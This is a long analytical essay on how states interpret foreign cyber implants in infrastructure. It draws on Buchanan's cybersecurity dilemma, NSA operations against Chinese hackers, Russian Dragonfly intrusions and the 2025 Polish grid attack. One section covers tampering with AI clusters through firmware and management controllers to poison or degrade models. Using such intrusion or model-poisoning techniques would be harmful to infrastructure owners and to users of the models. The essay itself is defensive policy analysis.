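# How governments read cyber implants found in infrastructure, and what that implies for tampered AI hardware

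## What prepositioning is and how a found implant can be read

Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to another country's computer systems in peacetime so as to be able to disrupt them later. Governments have repeatedly found foreign intruders inside power grids, water utilities and communications networks, often while services were still running normally. A government that finds an intruder has to decide what the access is for. The intruder may be collecting information, preparing for war, or even hoping to be noticed so that the victim takes warning. The technical evidence rarely settles which, but the government's response depends on the answer, because removing the intruder is enough for espionage but not for military preparation.

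*Access* is the ability to enter and move within someone else's system, whether or not the intruder has done anything with it. An *implant* is code or a physical component placed in a system without its owner's knowledge to spy on, control or damage it. A *reading* is the purpose that a government attributes to an implant or intrusion it has found.

Suppose engineers at a water utility find an administrator account that none of them created, on a server that can send commands to the pumps. The account is eight months old and, as far as anyone can tell, its user has never sent the pumps a command.

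### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has five stages. The first is entry, through means such as a phishing email or a stolen password. *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* (Brown, 2015) recounts how a foreign intelligence agency got into classified US networks in 2008 through an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The second stage is persistence, in which the intruder adds accounts or hidden programs to keep access after passwords change and administrators patch their software. The third is reconnaissance, in which the intruder maps the network, reads its documents and learns what each machine does. The fourth is the payload, the code or list of commands that will produce the final effect. The fifth is the trigger that sets off the payload, such as a date or an order from a remote operator.

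A spy and a saboteur do the same things up to the end of reconnaissance. According to the US National Academies, both need a vulnerability, access to it and a payload to run, and only the payload distinguishes them. Brown places the difference later, at the point of harm. That seems more accurate, because someone with administrator access can copy or delete files without any new code. Brown notes that the intruders in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures used the same malware to steal data and then to destroy it.

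Attacks on industrial equipment need more work, which spreads the stages out in time and place. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, split such an attack in two. The first half is espionage, in which the attackers get in, stay in and copy engineering files. In the second half they build a payload for one particular plant, test it and deliver it. They normally build and test it on their own premises, using the stolen files and similar equipment, since only a brazen attacker would experiment on the live plant. So if the engineers at the water utility look for a payload and find none, the attackers may still be testing one in another country. Assante and Lee suggest that intelligence agencies can sometimes spot the unusual equipment purchases that such testing requires. The utility itself has almost no chance of spotting them.

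### What the access might be for

On the *espionage reading*, the intruder wants information. At a water utility, that might be customer records or a way into a more valuable network. Brown points out that thieves reached the data of 70 million customers of Target, a US retailer, with credentials stolen from its air-conditioning contractor. A government that concludes an implant is there for espionage treats it as a counterintelligence problem. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, set out the steps for Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spied on Americans through their telephone companies. Investigators find out how far the intruders got, contain them and remove them, and the companies then rebuild the weak equipment. Lonergan and Poznansky see little use in threats, because the secrets are already gone and states more or less accept that they all spy. James Clapper,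 then the US director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" after China took the personnel records of millions of federal employees.

On the *preparation reading*, the intruder wants to be able to disrupt the system in a future crisis or war. Brown compares keeping such access to planting explosives for later use. Lonergan and Poznansky use the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside US infrastructure, to argue that deterrence might work here because the attack has not happened yet. But the victim has to deter the war in which the intruder would use the access. Meanwhile, the victim removes whatever access it can find and prepares to keep operating if the system fails.

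A discovery in the middle of a crisis is more dangerous. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a confrontation between the United States and China might escalate, describes four ways leaders could respond. They might strike because the intrusion itself frightens them, or because they had other reasons to strike and the intrusion convinces them to act. They might dismiss it as bluster. Or they might take the threat seriously but hold back because the stakes do not merit a war. Surveys, simulations and observational data show little link between cyber attacks and escalation. But none of that evidence comes from a military crisis between great powers, because by 2020 there had not been one since the two countries began building these capabilities in the mid-2000s.

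On the *signal reading*, the intruder wants the victim to find the access and take it as a warning. Libicki (2013) examined this idea for the Pentagon in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*. The most obvious method, according to a passage quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013), is to break in, "leave a calling card" and hope that word of it reaches the national leadership. A government that reads an implant this way has to work out what the warning is about, and then whether to heed it, answer in kind or ignore it. But a calling card looks much like carelessness or haste. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* says that an easily found intrusion may belong to someone who meant to use it at once and did not take the time to hide, so what looks like a warning could instead mean that an attack is days away.

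*Active sabotage* is damage or degradation already under way when the victim finds the implant. The victim's first job is to stop it and restore service, then to decide whether it amounts to a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits, and whether to retaliate. A victim can miss sabotage altogether, though. Assante and Lee describe attackers who feed plant operators false readings that make everything look normal, and they list the slow degrading of manufactured goods among the harms that the industry underrates. They also warn that merely scanning a control network for devices can make its communication cards fail. A spy may therefore accidentally cause a fault that the victim mistakes for an attack.

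### The intruder's intention and the victim's reading

A victim can badly misread what an intruder intends. In 1998, during high tension with Iraq, someone broke into the US military's logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that the intruders could stall a deployment. Investigators traced the break-in, known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. States also enter rivals' networks to see what attacks are coming, and the rival can easily mistake this for preparation for an attack, a problem Buchanan names in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

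Buchanan expects three things to influence a government's judgement: how much it trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. None of these is a property of the implant, so two governments could find the same administrator account on the same kind of server and reasonably interpret it differently.

An intruder's intention can also change. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites some evidence that the hackers who caused Ukraine's first blackout, in December 2015, began as spies and turned to attack later. *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text from 2013, says that an operator can "just press a key" to turn surveillance into attack. This makes it hard for an intruder who means no harm to convince the victim. Admitting to the access helps the victim remove it, and a promise never to use it for an attack is not very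 credible when the intruder's purpose can change so quickly.

### Why states build access years ahead

Much of the development of a serious cyber weapon depends on being inside the target network, and the result fits hardly any other network. The Stuxnet code, which manipulated Iran's nuclear centrifuges, would have been no use against North Korea's. A missile, by contrast, can be built at home before anyone decides where to aim it. US military doctrine calls the groundwork inside a target network "operational preparation of the environment", a term that covers much the same activity as prepositioning.

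The Ukrainian blackout of 23 December 2015 shows how long prepositioning can take. According to an account from the University of Washington, the attackers began reconnaissance and sent their first phishing emails as early as May 2014, and their malware was on the utilities' systems about six months before they cut the power. In the meantime, they collected the credentials that grid operators used to reach the control centres remotely, and explored the networks behind them.

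Planners in Washington and Beijing have both written that cyber attacks can require long preparation. A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year warned that an offensive capability "may require considerable time and effort" if access to the target does not already exist. It told agencies to identify targets and maintain capabilities against them. A 2015 book from Chinese military research institutes says that a cyber attack with significant effects requires ample preparation beforehand and is "not a decision that one makes as the situation requires". *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which quotes both documents, concludes that it is almost certainly too late to start once a crisis has begun. Some attacks need no such preparation. The floods of traffic that Iran aimed at US banks in 2012 are an example, but they did little damage.

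AI may shorten the timetable. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study of Chinese hacking by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that AI tools can now find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than defenders can patch them. That speeds up entry and could speed up later stages, though an attacker who wants a precise effect still has to learn the layout of the particular plant.

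A state that only wants the option of attacking has to start as early as one that has decided to attack, so an implant found in peacetime is poor evidence that an attack is near. But defenders search hardest during a crisis, so they may discover access that has sat unused for years just when it looks most like the start of a war.

### Control systems, firmware and management controllers

The kind of machine an intruder has accessed is a clue to the intruder's purpose. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. Their designers aim for long life and reliability, and have often put security second. Brown argues that states do not keep secrets on utility systems, so what an intruder learns there is probably useful only for attacking them. *Defining espionage vs. pre-positioning for attacks is key to battling state actors*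 (Temple-Raston, 2024) reports that Anne Neuberger, then the White House's top cyber official, reasoned in the same way about Volt Typhoon, saying that water and civilian airport systems have "very little intelligence value". The inference is good but incomplete, because an intruder can also use a badly defended control system to reach other networks, as attackers used an air-conditioning contractor to reach Target's.

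*Firmware* is low-level software, stored in a device, that starts and controls the device's hardware. Reinstalling the operating system leaves firmware untouched, so an implant there can outlast a thorough clean-up. Brown cites altered disk-drive firmware that preserved stolen data through military-grade wiping. Attackers can also use firmware to wreck a device. According to the CyOTE (2025) case study from the Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers in the Ukrainian blackout sent a malicious firmware update that disabled converters in the utilities' communications equipment. Engineers restored power within six hours by going to the substations and operating them by hand, and the utilities were still running them manually more than two months later.

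Servers usually contain a second, smaller computer called a *management controller*. It sits on the server's board and lets a technician monitor, restart and update the machine remotely, whatever the main software is doing. An intruder who takes over the controller can do the same, working at a level below any security program running on the server.

### AI clusters

A *national AI cluster* is a large set of AI chips and servers that a state treats as strategically important, though the owner may well be a private company. The state values the cluster for the models trained and run on it. Ferren and colleagues describe models that can both break into software and harden it at scale, and they put the US lead over China in AI at only months. A few months of spoiled training, or a rival's copy of the finished model, could be enough to erase a lead that short.

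Public reporting to the end of November 2026 shows no established case of a foreign state tampering with such a cluster. This is weak reassurance, since a government that discovered one would have reasons to keep quiet about it. The reporting does cover research and crime. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports an October warning from the security firm Eclypsium that hackers could bias a model by altering the layers beneath it, including firmware and management processors. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping a single bit in a graphics chip's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Thieves have also been hijacking data-centre equipment in transit, worth hundreds of millions of dollars according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*,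 and sending hardware on to China. They want the chips for themselves, but an intelligence service could also intercept such a shipment, open it, alter the hardware and send it on its way, a practice known as *interdiction*.

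## Defensive intrusions that look like preparation for attack

In 2009 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was inside the computers of Chinese hackers, trying to learn what they would do next to American networks. Buchanan uses the case to show that a state can break into another state's systems for defensive reasons. If the Chinese had noticed the intrusion, they would have had little reason to believe it was defensive.

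### BYZANTINE CANDOR

The NSA gave Chinese intrusions the code name BYZANTINE HADES. They had hit US agencies, foreign governments and defence contractors since at least 2003, according to a State Department cable quoted by The Washington Times (2011). One group under that name, BYZANTINE CANDOR, concentrated on the Defense Department, commercial oil deals, and current political and economic events, according to leaked documents reported by the Washington Free Beacon.

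Defenders at the NSA's Threat Operations Center wanted to know more about the group, so they asked for help from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. Hackers usually hide their location by routing their traffic through machines they have taken over elsewhere. TAO broke into some of these intermediate machines and watched the Chinese operators work. It then traced them back and broke into five of the computers they launched their operations from. In late October 2009, according to the Free Beacon, the NSA reached a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) linked to the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, China's counterpart to the NSA.

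The five computers held information useful to a defender, including material on future targets, with biographies of senior White House officials and contractors' employees, as well as source code and new tools. The material also showed which software flaws the group was exploiting. With that knowledge, defenders can block the group's servers, write rules that detect its malware, and check whether it has already got in. The NSA fed intelligence of this kind into an automated system on the networks it protects, which could block hostile traffic, slow it down, or let the attacker believe that an attack had worked when it had never reached its target. By 2011 the agency was using the system against 28 categories of threat. Its defenders had also stopped a BYZANTINE HADES intrusion attempt against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Buchanan does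 not attribute that success to the five computers, so his case for their value rests on what they contained.

In Defense One's interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan wondered whether the Chinese would have recognised the intrusion as defensive if they had found it. They would have had little evidence that it was. Their security team would have seen a foreign agency on computers that the Chinese state used for intelligence work, with enough access to do damage as well as copy files. Tracing the intruder to TAO would not have helped much either. *Tailored Access Operations 2007*, a set of internal TAO slides published by The Intercept in 2019, describes the unit's mission as collecting foreign intelligence, providing access for authorised attacks, and hunting foreign hackers on foreign networks. The devices the unit aims to subvert include industrial control systems.

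China did later accuse TAO of another intrusion, at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which runs a government-backed aeronautics programme. According to The Stack's *China details custom offensive tools*, Chinese authorities also said that TAO controlled tens of thousands of network devices in China. They described the university breach as data theft, but an official commentary quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack* warned that foreign spies were also targeting critical infrastructure. Chinese leaders' public statements may not reflect what they believe, but this is some evidence that they would treat a TAO intrusion as espionage and still worry about what else the access was for.

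The purpose of a defensive intrusion can also change. NSA (2011), an article in the agency's staff newsletter, describes a sister group, BYZANTINE RAPTOR. In July 2009, analysts studying malicious files sent to Defense Department users found the address of a server that controlled the group's operations. TAO gained lasting access to it. The server was also being used in a Chinese operation against the United Nations, so the NSA began to collect documents that China had stolen from the UN, and its UN specialists wrote three intelligence reports from them. The same access that the NSA had gained while protecting the Defense Department now let it spy indirectly on the UN.

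### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state takes measures to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and do the same, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if none of them wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that two variables explain why the problem is so much worse at some times than at others. The first is whether offence has the advantage, which roughly means that attacking is easier than protecting what one has. The second is whether offensive and defensive postures can be told apart. Buchanan's illustration is that walls and towers cannot move, so they frighten the neighbours less than tanks and bombers do. Together the variables give four situations.

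| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | The most dangerous case: a state that only wants safety acquires the same forces as an aggressor and may gain by striking first | A dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening others as much |
| **Postures look different** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show what they are by what they build, and others get some warning | The safest case: states can defend themselves cheaply and visibly |

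Buchanan calls the same problem in computer networks the *cybersecurity dilemma*. It resembles the top left cell of the table because a defensive intrusion looks like an offensive one and most policymakers think attackers have the advantage.

Scholars dispute whether they are right. In *Roundtable 10-6*, Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) debated the book with Buchanan. Rebecca Slayton, one of the reviewers, objected that cyberspace is not uniform and so cannot favour one side. Getting into an office network connected to the internet is far easier than getting into an isolated one in a hostile country, so the balance has to be judged for each pair of adversaries. Buchanan agreed, but replied that what scholars think hardly matters, because generals in 1914 wrongly believed that attack had the advantage and their belief still helped to bring on the war.

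This is a good answer, but it doesn't resolve a problem that Slayton also raised. Officials who emphasize the attacker's advantage are often asking for money and authority, and security companies profit from the same fears. If so, some of the fear comes from domestic politics, and a rival could not remove it by behaving better. Slayton also cites a contrary argument by Erik Gartzke that easy cyber attacks would help the defender if an invading army depends more on its communications than a defending army does.

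### Intruders must act early

Buchanan's first premise is that a state that wants the option of a serious cyber attack has to break into its target long before it needs that option. In *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of the book, Kello (2017) illustrates this with Nitro Zeus, a US plan in case nuclear diplomacy with Iran failed. American hackers broke into systems at the Fordo nuclear facility and into Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems while the US government was still seeking a peaceful settlement. An Iranian engineer who found these intrusions would have had good reason to expect an attack, even though Washington hoped never to make one.

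Slayton accepts that intruders start early but doubts that access lasts as long as Buchanan suggests. The longer intruders wait, the more likely someone is to find them, and the target may unknowingly cut off their access by replacing a machine. If Slayton is right, the dilemma gets worse, because intruders have to keep going back to renew their access, risking discovery each time, and in a crisis may be tempted to use it before they lose it.

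### Defenders gain from intruding

The most original part of the argument is the premise that defenders also benefit from breaking in, and BYZANTINE CANDOR is the main evidence for it. Malware in development is not visible from outside. Kello contrasts this with conventional war, where a state can watch enemy troops by satellite without entering enemy territory.

The United States may need defensive intrusions less than most other states. It can monitor a large share of the world's internet traffic through partnerships with telecommunications companies, and Canada has more than 200 sensors worldwide for similar work. Buchanan infers that states without these advantages have to rely more on breaking into networks. That is plausible, but the detailed evidence comes from American documents leaked by Edward Snowden, so we can only guess how often Russia or China hacks for defence.

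Buchanan argues that well-resourced states can often tell who is behind an intrusion, in reply to the objection that attribution is too hard for defenders to know whose network to enter or for victims to know whom to fear. A state that cannot tell, he adds, has a motive to break into the suspects' networks and look. The United States did something like this with North Korea. According to a report quoted in Common Dreams' *Surveillance Just First Phase* (2015), the NSA set out to place malware on many of the computers used by the North's hackers, a force that South Korea's military put at about 6,000 people. Schneier on Security's *New NSA Documents on Offensive Cyberoperations* (2015) notes that this access then supplied evidence for blaming North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures.

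Carelessness also helps investigators identify intruders. According to inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), an alleged NSA operator at work in the Chinese university's network forgot to change a script's settings. The resulting error message exposed a directory name that Chinese investigators associated with TAO.

But spies who hack other spies make attribution harder for everyone else. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (2017), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, warns of confusion when one agency reuses another's code or uses its control servers. If a third country had found hostile traffic coming from one of the machines that both BYZANTINE CANDOR and TAO had penetrated, it could easily have blamed the wrong one.

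Private hackers add to the doubt. Nina Kollars, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that skilled people move in and out of government service, and suggests that a victim unsure whether a state was involved may decide not to escalate. Kello also criticises Buchanan for concentrating on states, but expects private hackers to make the dilemma worse. The Solar Sunrise break-in of 1998 supports Kello, since American officials suspected Iraq before they found that teenagers were responsible, and a frightened government might act on such a suspicion without waiting for proof.

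### Any intrusion is a threat

Even an intruder with defensive aims has at least as much access as attackers needed to wipe computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony Pictures and the Sands casino company. Buchanan therefore argues that every intrusion into an important network threatens its owner. Intruders may also cause damage by accident. Snowden has said that a botched espionage attempt cut off Syria's internet connection in 2012. Buchanan says it is hard to know whether the story is true, but a government that finds spies in its power grid has to consider the possibility of an accident.

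Kello also stresses that governments in older rivalries had a fair idea of each other's weapons, even when they doubted each other's intentions. Now they know that their rivals have cyber weapons, but not how powerful those weapons are or where they are aimed.

Buchanan argues that a cyber threat can provoke a response without endangering a country's survival, against sceptics who say states need not panic because cyber threats are not existential. He is right, but the response need not be military. Jon Lindsay, the third reviewer in the roundtable, observes that victims of cyber attacks have done nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated covertly, and that players in wargames hesitated to use cyber weapons. Lindsay sees two reasons for restraint. Hacking is so useful for gathering intelligence that an intruder may not want to lose its access by attacking, and a victim that finds its rival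 deep inside its networks may prefer to make concessions. Buchanan's book opens with an American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis, and Lindsay notes that the incident did not start a war, although it might have.

Buchanan conceded in 2018 that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike. But officials have been quick to describe intrusions in terms of war. In the late 1990s, in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers collected large amounts of information from unclassified American networks. According to Defense One, Richard Clarke, then a senior national security official, called it pre-war reconnaissance. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. German intelligence officials reacted more calmly to BYZANTINE HADES in 2008, calling it espionage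 and a significant threat. These cases support Buchanan's view that officials easily misread intrusions, and since neither government went to war, they also support Lindsay's view of how officials respond.

Capabilities may also be too unequal for a discovery to matter. A weak state already knows that a strong one can hurt it, so it learns little from finding another implant. Buchanan replies that the dilemma still applies to well-matched rivals, and that rich countries have reason to fear even weak attackers. The objection has some force in a case like Nitro Zeus, since after Stuxnet Iran hardly needed another discovery to learn what the United States could do. But by finding the access, Iran would still have learned which systems to worry about, and perhaps that the Americans were planning for war.

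### Nuclear command systems

A misreading would be most dangerous in the networks that control nuclear weapons and warn of attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains why a state might hack these networks for defensive reasons. Nuclear powers want to know at all times what their rivals' forces are doing, above all in a crisis. No practical fleet of high-resolution satellites in low orbit can keep one place in view continuously, but malware in the command system might be able to monitor those forces without interruption.

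The rival that finds the malware has to work out what it does, and in a crisis that may take longer than its leaders have. Even if analysts prove that the code can only copy data, an attacker could use the same flaw to install something destructive until the analysts find and fix that flaw. Acton gives two other ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. Malware meant for conventional military systems might spread to nuclear ones, or the state might blame its opponent for a third country's intrusion.

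If American leaders believed during a war with Russia that hackers were attacking the US early-warning system, they might conclude that Russia was trying to weaken US missile defences before a nuclear strike, because those defences use data from the system. When Acton wrote, US policy explicitly kept open the option of answering a non-nuclear attack on such systems with nuclear weapons. Acton thinks that even a lesser response, such as a nuclear threat, could escalate the war.

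Even without an intrusion, a government that thinks highly of its rival's hackers may interpret an ordinary malfunction as an attack, because good malware is hard to detect. The operators have a motive to agree, since they might otherwise take the blame for the fault. In peacetime, fear of hacking could lead a state to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case someone hacked them, or to let more officers order a launch, in case communications failed.

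Acton is describing possibilities, and Lindsay's complaint that cyber scholars struggle to show that what is possible is also probable applies here too. Acton thinks that an actual cyber attack on nuclear command would at most delay a launch, and he reports that Russian experts disagree about whether their own systems are vulnerable at all. But Acton's argument depends only on leaders fearing such an attack, and Chinese analysts do appear to worry about one.

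### Intruders who do want to be able to attack

The security dilemma is about states that frighten each other without meaning harm. It applies much less to a state that wants to coerce or damage its rival. Slayton points out that the United States and Israel broke into Iran's enrichment plant to stop an Iranian bomb, not to protect their own networks. Chinese industrial spies, likewise, seek economic and sometimes military gain. Owners of the networks targeted in these cases would have been right to feel threatened.

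Nitro Zeus is a harder case. The United States wanted to be able to attack Iran but hoped it would not have to. An Iranian official who feared an imminent attack would have been right that the United States could attack but wrong that it was about to. Most states that preposition for war probably also want the option to attack and hope not to need it.

The location of an intrusion can sometimes rule out a defensive motive. A defender who wants to know what Chinese hackers are planning breaks into the hackers' computers or the servers they work through, so defense is a serious explanation for an intrusion into a military hacking unit's network. A controller that opens and closes valves at a water utility holds no information about such plans, so an intruder there is very unlikely to be protecting anything.

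### Remedies and their adoption

To reduce the danger, Buchanan proposes that states improve their basic defences, build trust with their main rivals, and show good faith by unilaterally giving up some of their own advantages. For example, they could support stronger encryption or disclose zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Disclosing a zero-day is more convincing than a speech because the state loses a way into other people's networks.

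Better defences are the most promising of these, because a state that can keep hackers out of its own networks has less need to break into theirs. Slayton notes that most successful intrusions use known flaws that the owners could in principle have patched. The obstacle is partly political, because private companies own about 90 per cent of the US power grid, and Buchanan told Defense One that they appeared to want neither regulation nor government staff in their networks. Arms control looks less promising because, as Kello points out, code has almost no mass and inspectors could not easily verify a limit on it.

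Disclosure also has drawbacks for defenders. The NSA may have been tracking some of the tools of Dark Hotel, a hacking group believed to be South Korean, in 2011, about three years before the wider security community discovered them. Boldizsár Bencsáth, one of the Hungarian researchers who worked this out, asked in The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018) whether the agency should have published some of what it knew. That could have protected the group's victims, but the hackers would also have learned that someone was watching them.

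Governments have taken up little of this. In November 2017 the White House published a charter for deciding which zero-days US agencies disclose, but it lets agencies keep the flaws they consider valuable enough. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found in 2020 that official US policy recognised the risk of others mistaking espionage for attack preparation, but that recent changes in US strategy may have increased it. In 2018 the Pentagon had adopted a policy of "defending forward", which means stopping hostile activity at its source, often in foreign networks. Chinese writings acknowledged that the two kinds of intrusion are hard to distinguish but did not discuss how confusing them could lead to escalation. The United States and China had no crisis hotline specific to cyberspace and poor prospects for official talks.

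For nuclear systems, Acton recommends that states unilaterally hold back from risky intrusions and try to agree on norms of behaviour. A later joint study by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, summarised in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, found that the major powers had still not set up effective ways to reduce the risk from cyber attacks on nuclear command.

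## Russian access to the US grid and the 2025 attack in Poland

From about 2012, Russian hackers broke into the networks of American energy companies. They were probably either spying or preparing to cut the power, since defence is an unlikely motive for breaking into a power company. Security companies call the group Dragonfly, Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, among other names, and the US government says it belongs to Centre 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). For more than a decade, nobody publicly linked the group to a destructive attack. In December 2025, someone tried to wreck equipment at energy sites across Poland, and Polish investigators traced the attack to Dragonfly.

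### Dragonfly in American energy networks

In its first campaign, from 2012 to 2014, the group reached energy companies through their suppliers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the hackers broke into firms that make industrial control systems and hid malware called Havex in those firms' software updates. Customers who installed an update also installed a back door that let the hackers scan for more control equipment. Also using phishing emails and infected websites, the hackers put malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad, including controllers at power companies.

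The second campaign, from 2014 to 2017, was more selective. The hackers sent phishing emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations, and also targeted US agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One of the companies they got into was Wolf Creek, which runs a nuclear power plant in Kansas. They reached its business network, whose computers have no direct connection to the plant's controls.

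In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI described the group's methods in a public alert, US-CERT's *TA18-074A*. The hackers first broke into small suppliers with weak security, then used those suppliers' networks and email accounts to reach the energy companies. They altered trade websites so that a visiting engineer's computer would send them a scrambled form of the engineer's password. They also emailed fake CVs for control-system engineers. They downloaded a small photograph from one company's human resources page. When enlarged, it showed the models and status of control equipment in the background. Once inside an energy company, they browsed its file servers and collected information about its control systems.

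It is less clear how close the hackers came to operating those systems. The department's briefing slides, CISA's *Russian Activity Webinar Slides*, say the American targets were mainly in power generation, transmission and distribution. In July 2018 a department official told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had got far enough to throw switches. The department then explained that the one control system they had entered belonged to a very small generator, whose loss would not have affected the wider grid. The hackers are therefore known to have reached mostly office computers and documents about control systems, which both a spy and a saboteur would want.

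### From espionage to preparation

The 2018 alert hardly discusses motive. It gives the hackers' "ultimate objective" as compromising the companies' networks, which doesn't explain why they wanted access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of U.S. energy and other critical infrastructure sectors* (2018), an entry in its database of state hacking, classifies the campaign as espionage. The US Treasury announced sanctions against Russia on the day of the alert. In a statement quoted in the University of Hawaii West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, 20 March 2018* (2018), Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin listed "intrusions targeting critical infrastructure" separately from "destructive cyber-attacks".

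By the time the Justice Department unsealed charges against three Centre 16 officers in March 2022, it saw the access as closer to preparation for disruption. It said the access would have allowed Russia to disrupt and damage the companies' systems "at a future time of its choosing", and it charged the three with conspiring to damage an energy facility. A grand jury had returned the indictment in August 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion cannot explain the change.

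The charge sounds stronger than the evidence in the announcement, which mentions no attempt by the three Dragonfly officers to shut anything down. Prosecutors inferred the officers' purpose from what their access made possible. The department unsealed a second indictment on the same day that did describe an attack. It alleged that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and his colleagues had put malware called Triton on the safety system of a foreign refinery, causing two emergency shutdowns.

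The US government's public response was mild, given that it suspected Russia was preparing for sabotage. The State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information, and CISA's *State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeted Energy Sector from 2011 to 2018* (2022) pointed companies to advice on protecting their networks. The United States had also reportedly placed code in Russia's grid.

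### The false alarm at Burlington Electric

American fears about the grid had already led to one serious misreading. On 29 December 2016, President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats over Russia's interference in the presidential election. The same day, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published technical signs of Russian hacking, including a list of internet addresses, and asked network owners to look for them. Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, checked its computers, found that a laptop had connected to one of the addresses, and told the government.

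On the evening of 30 December 2016 The Washington Post, citing US officials, wrongly reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a Vermont utility. The state's governor, Peter Shumlin, called Vladimir Putin one of the world's leading thugs. The report concerned a laptop that had no connection to the systems that run the grid. The utility, Burlington Electric, said so that night, and the Post changed its headline and added a correction.

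Three days later the Post reported that Russia did not appear to have targeted the utility. An employee had set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account. Computers elsewhere in the country had connected to the same IP address, and some of the traffic to it was probably harmless. Investigators found software on the laptop that criminals use to deliver malware, but did not connect it to the Russian operation.

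Officials treated a connection to a listed address as evidence of Russian hackers, although innocent computers also connected to it. The first report then wrongly treated a utility's laptop as part of the grid. Either mistake would have been easier to catch in a quieter week. The correction came quickly because the utility knew what the laptop was connected to and federal investigators could see the same traffic elsewhere.

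### The attack in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. It calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson. The hackers destroyed data and equipment without asking for a ransom, so investigators had much less doubt about their purpose than the Americans had about Dragonfly's.

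The hackers attacked the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. These substations usually have no staff on site, and the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely through a device called a remote terminal unit. Every affected substation had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites, so one stolen login may have given the hackers access to many of them. The hackers later reset the firewalls and erased the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in.

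Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory password. The hackers loaded corrupted firmware onto the most common make of remote terminal unit, which made the units restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another make. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty equipment. They also gave communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses to slow repairs.

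On some of the computers that display a substation's status, the attackers ran a wiper, malware that destroys data, which CERT Polska calls DynoWiper. It overwrites parts of each file with random bytes, which is faster than overwriting the whole file, and then deletes the files. At the manufacturing company, they used a different wiper, LazyWiper. A language model probably wrote much of it. Its method of overwriting files is slower than overwriting them completely, although it looks as if it should be faster.

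The attack took weeks to prepare. On 8 December the hackers changed settings on some of the substation computers so that they could copy files and run commands remotely, and on Christmas Day they scanned networks and tried passwords. The corrupted firmware was based on a version that none of the farms used, so the hackers probably got that version elsewhere. This fits Assante and Lee's observation that attackers prepare industrial weapons away from the target.

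Intruders had been in the large heat plant's systems for much longer. Between March and July 2025 someone took screenshots of its computers, opened machines with "scada" in their names (an abbreviation for software that supervises industrial equipment) and copied the database of user accounts. Similar activity began again late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible both times, though it thinks the pattern suggests a single group. If the plant had investigated in July, it would have found an intruder who was interested in control systems but had not damaged anything, and it would have faced the same uncertainty as the American companies.

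### Why supply held

Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The hackers had disabled communication and control equipment that the turbines and solar panels could run without. CERT Polska thinks the hackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. It says Poland's power system would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

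At the heat plant, security software stopped the wiper, DynoWiper, after it had started on more than 100 machines. The software watches decoy files and raises an alarm when a program starts to change them. The hackers tried a modified version later that day, which also failed, but they destroyed some data by attacking a server's disks directly.

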